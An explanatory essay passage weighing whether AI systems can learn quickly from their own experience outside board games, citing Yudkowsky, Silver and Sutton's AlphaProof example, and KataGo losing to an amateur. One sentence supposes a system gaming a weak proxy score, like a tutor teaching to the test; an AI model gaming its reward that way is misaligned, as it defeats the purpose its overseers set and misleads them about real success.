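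Yudkowsky anticipated the objection in 2017 and answered that people had the same closed system to learn from and still needed centuries. If a machine with all the information can do centuries of human learning in three days, anyone still hoping for slow progress must assume that information about the real world is hard to get, even for a system that thinks very fast. Yudkowsky suggested writing this assumption down and watching for evidence against it. His answer is good on the speed of learning, but faster learning doesn't shorten an experiment that has to wait for cells to grow or customers to buy something.

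David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that the method can work outside board games. They expect AI systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, because human data can't take them far beyond what people already know. Their example was AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated around 100 million more. A program checked every step of each proof, as the rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who wins. Mathematics therefore shares two of the three advantages of games, and so does much of programming, where a test can show whether the code works.

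For everything else, Silver and Sutton proposed using real-world measurements as the score, such as exam results for a tutor or a user's heart rate for a health adviser. These are much weaker measures of success than a win at Go, since a tutor, for instance, can raise exam results by teaching to the test. Even an exact score leaves gaps. KataGo trained on millions of games with perfect rules and an undisputed winner, but still lost 14 of 15 games to an amateur who knew about a kind of position it had hardly ever played.
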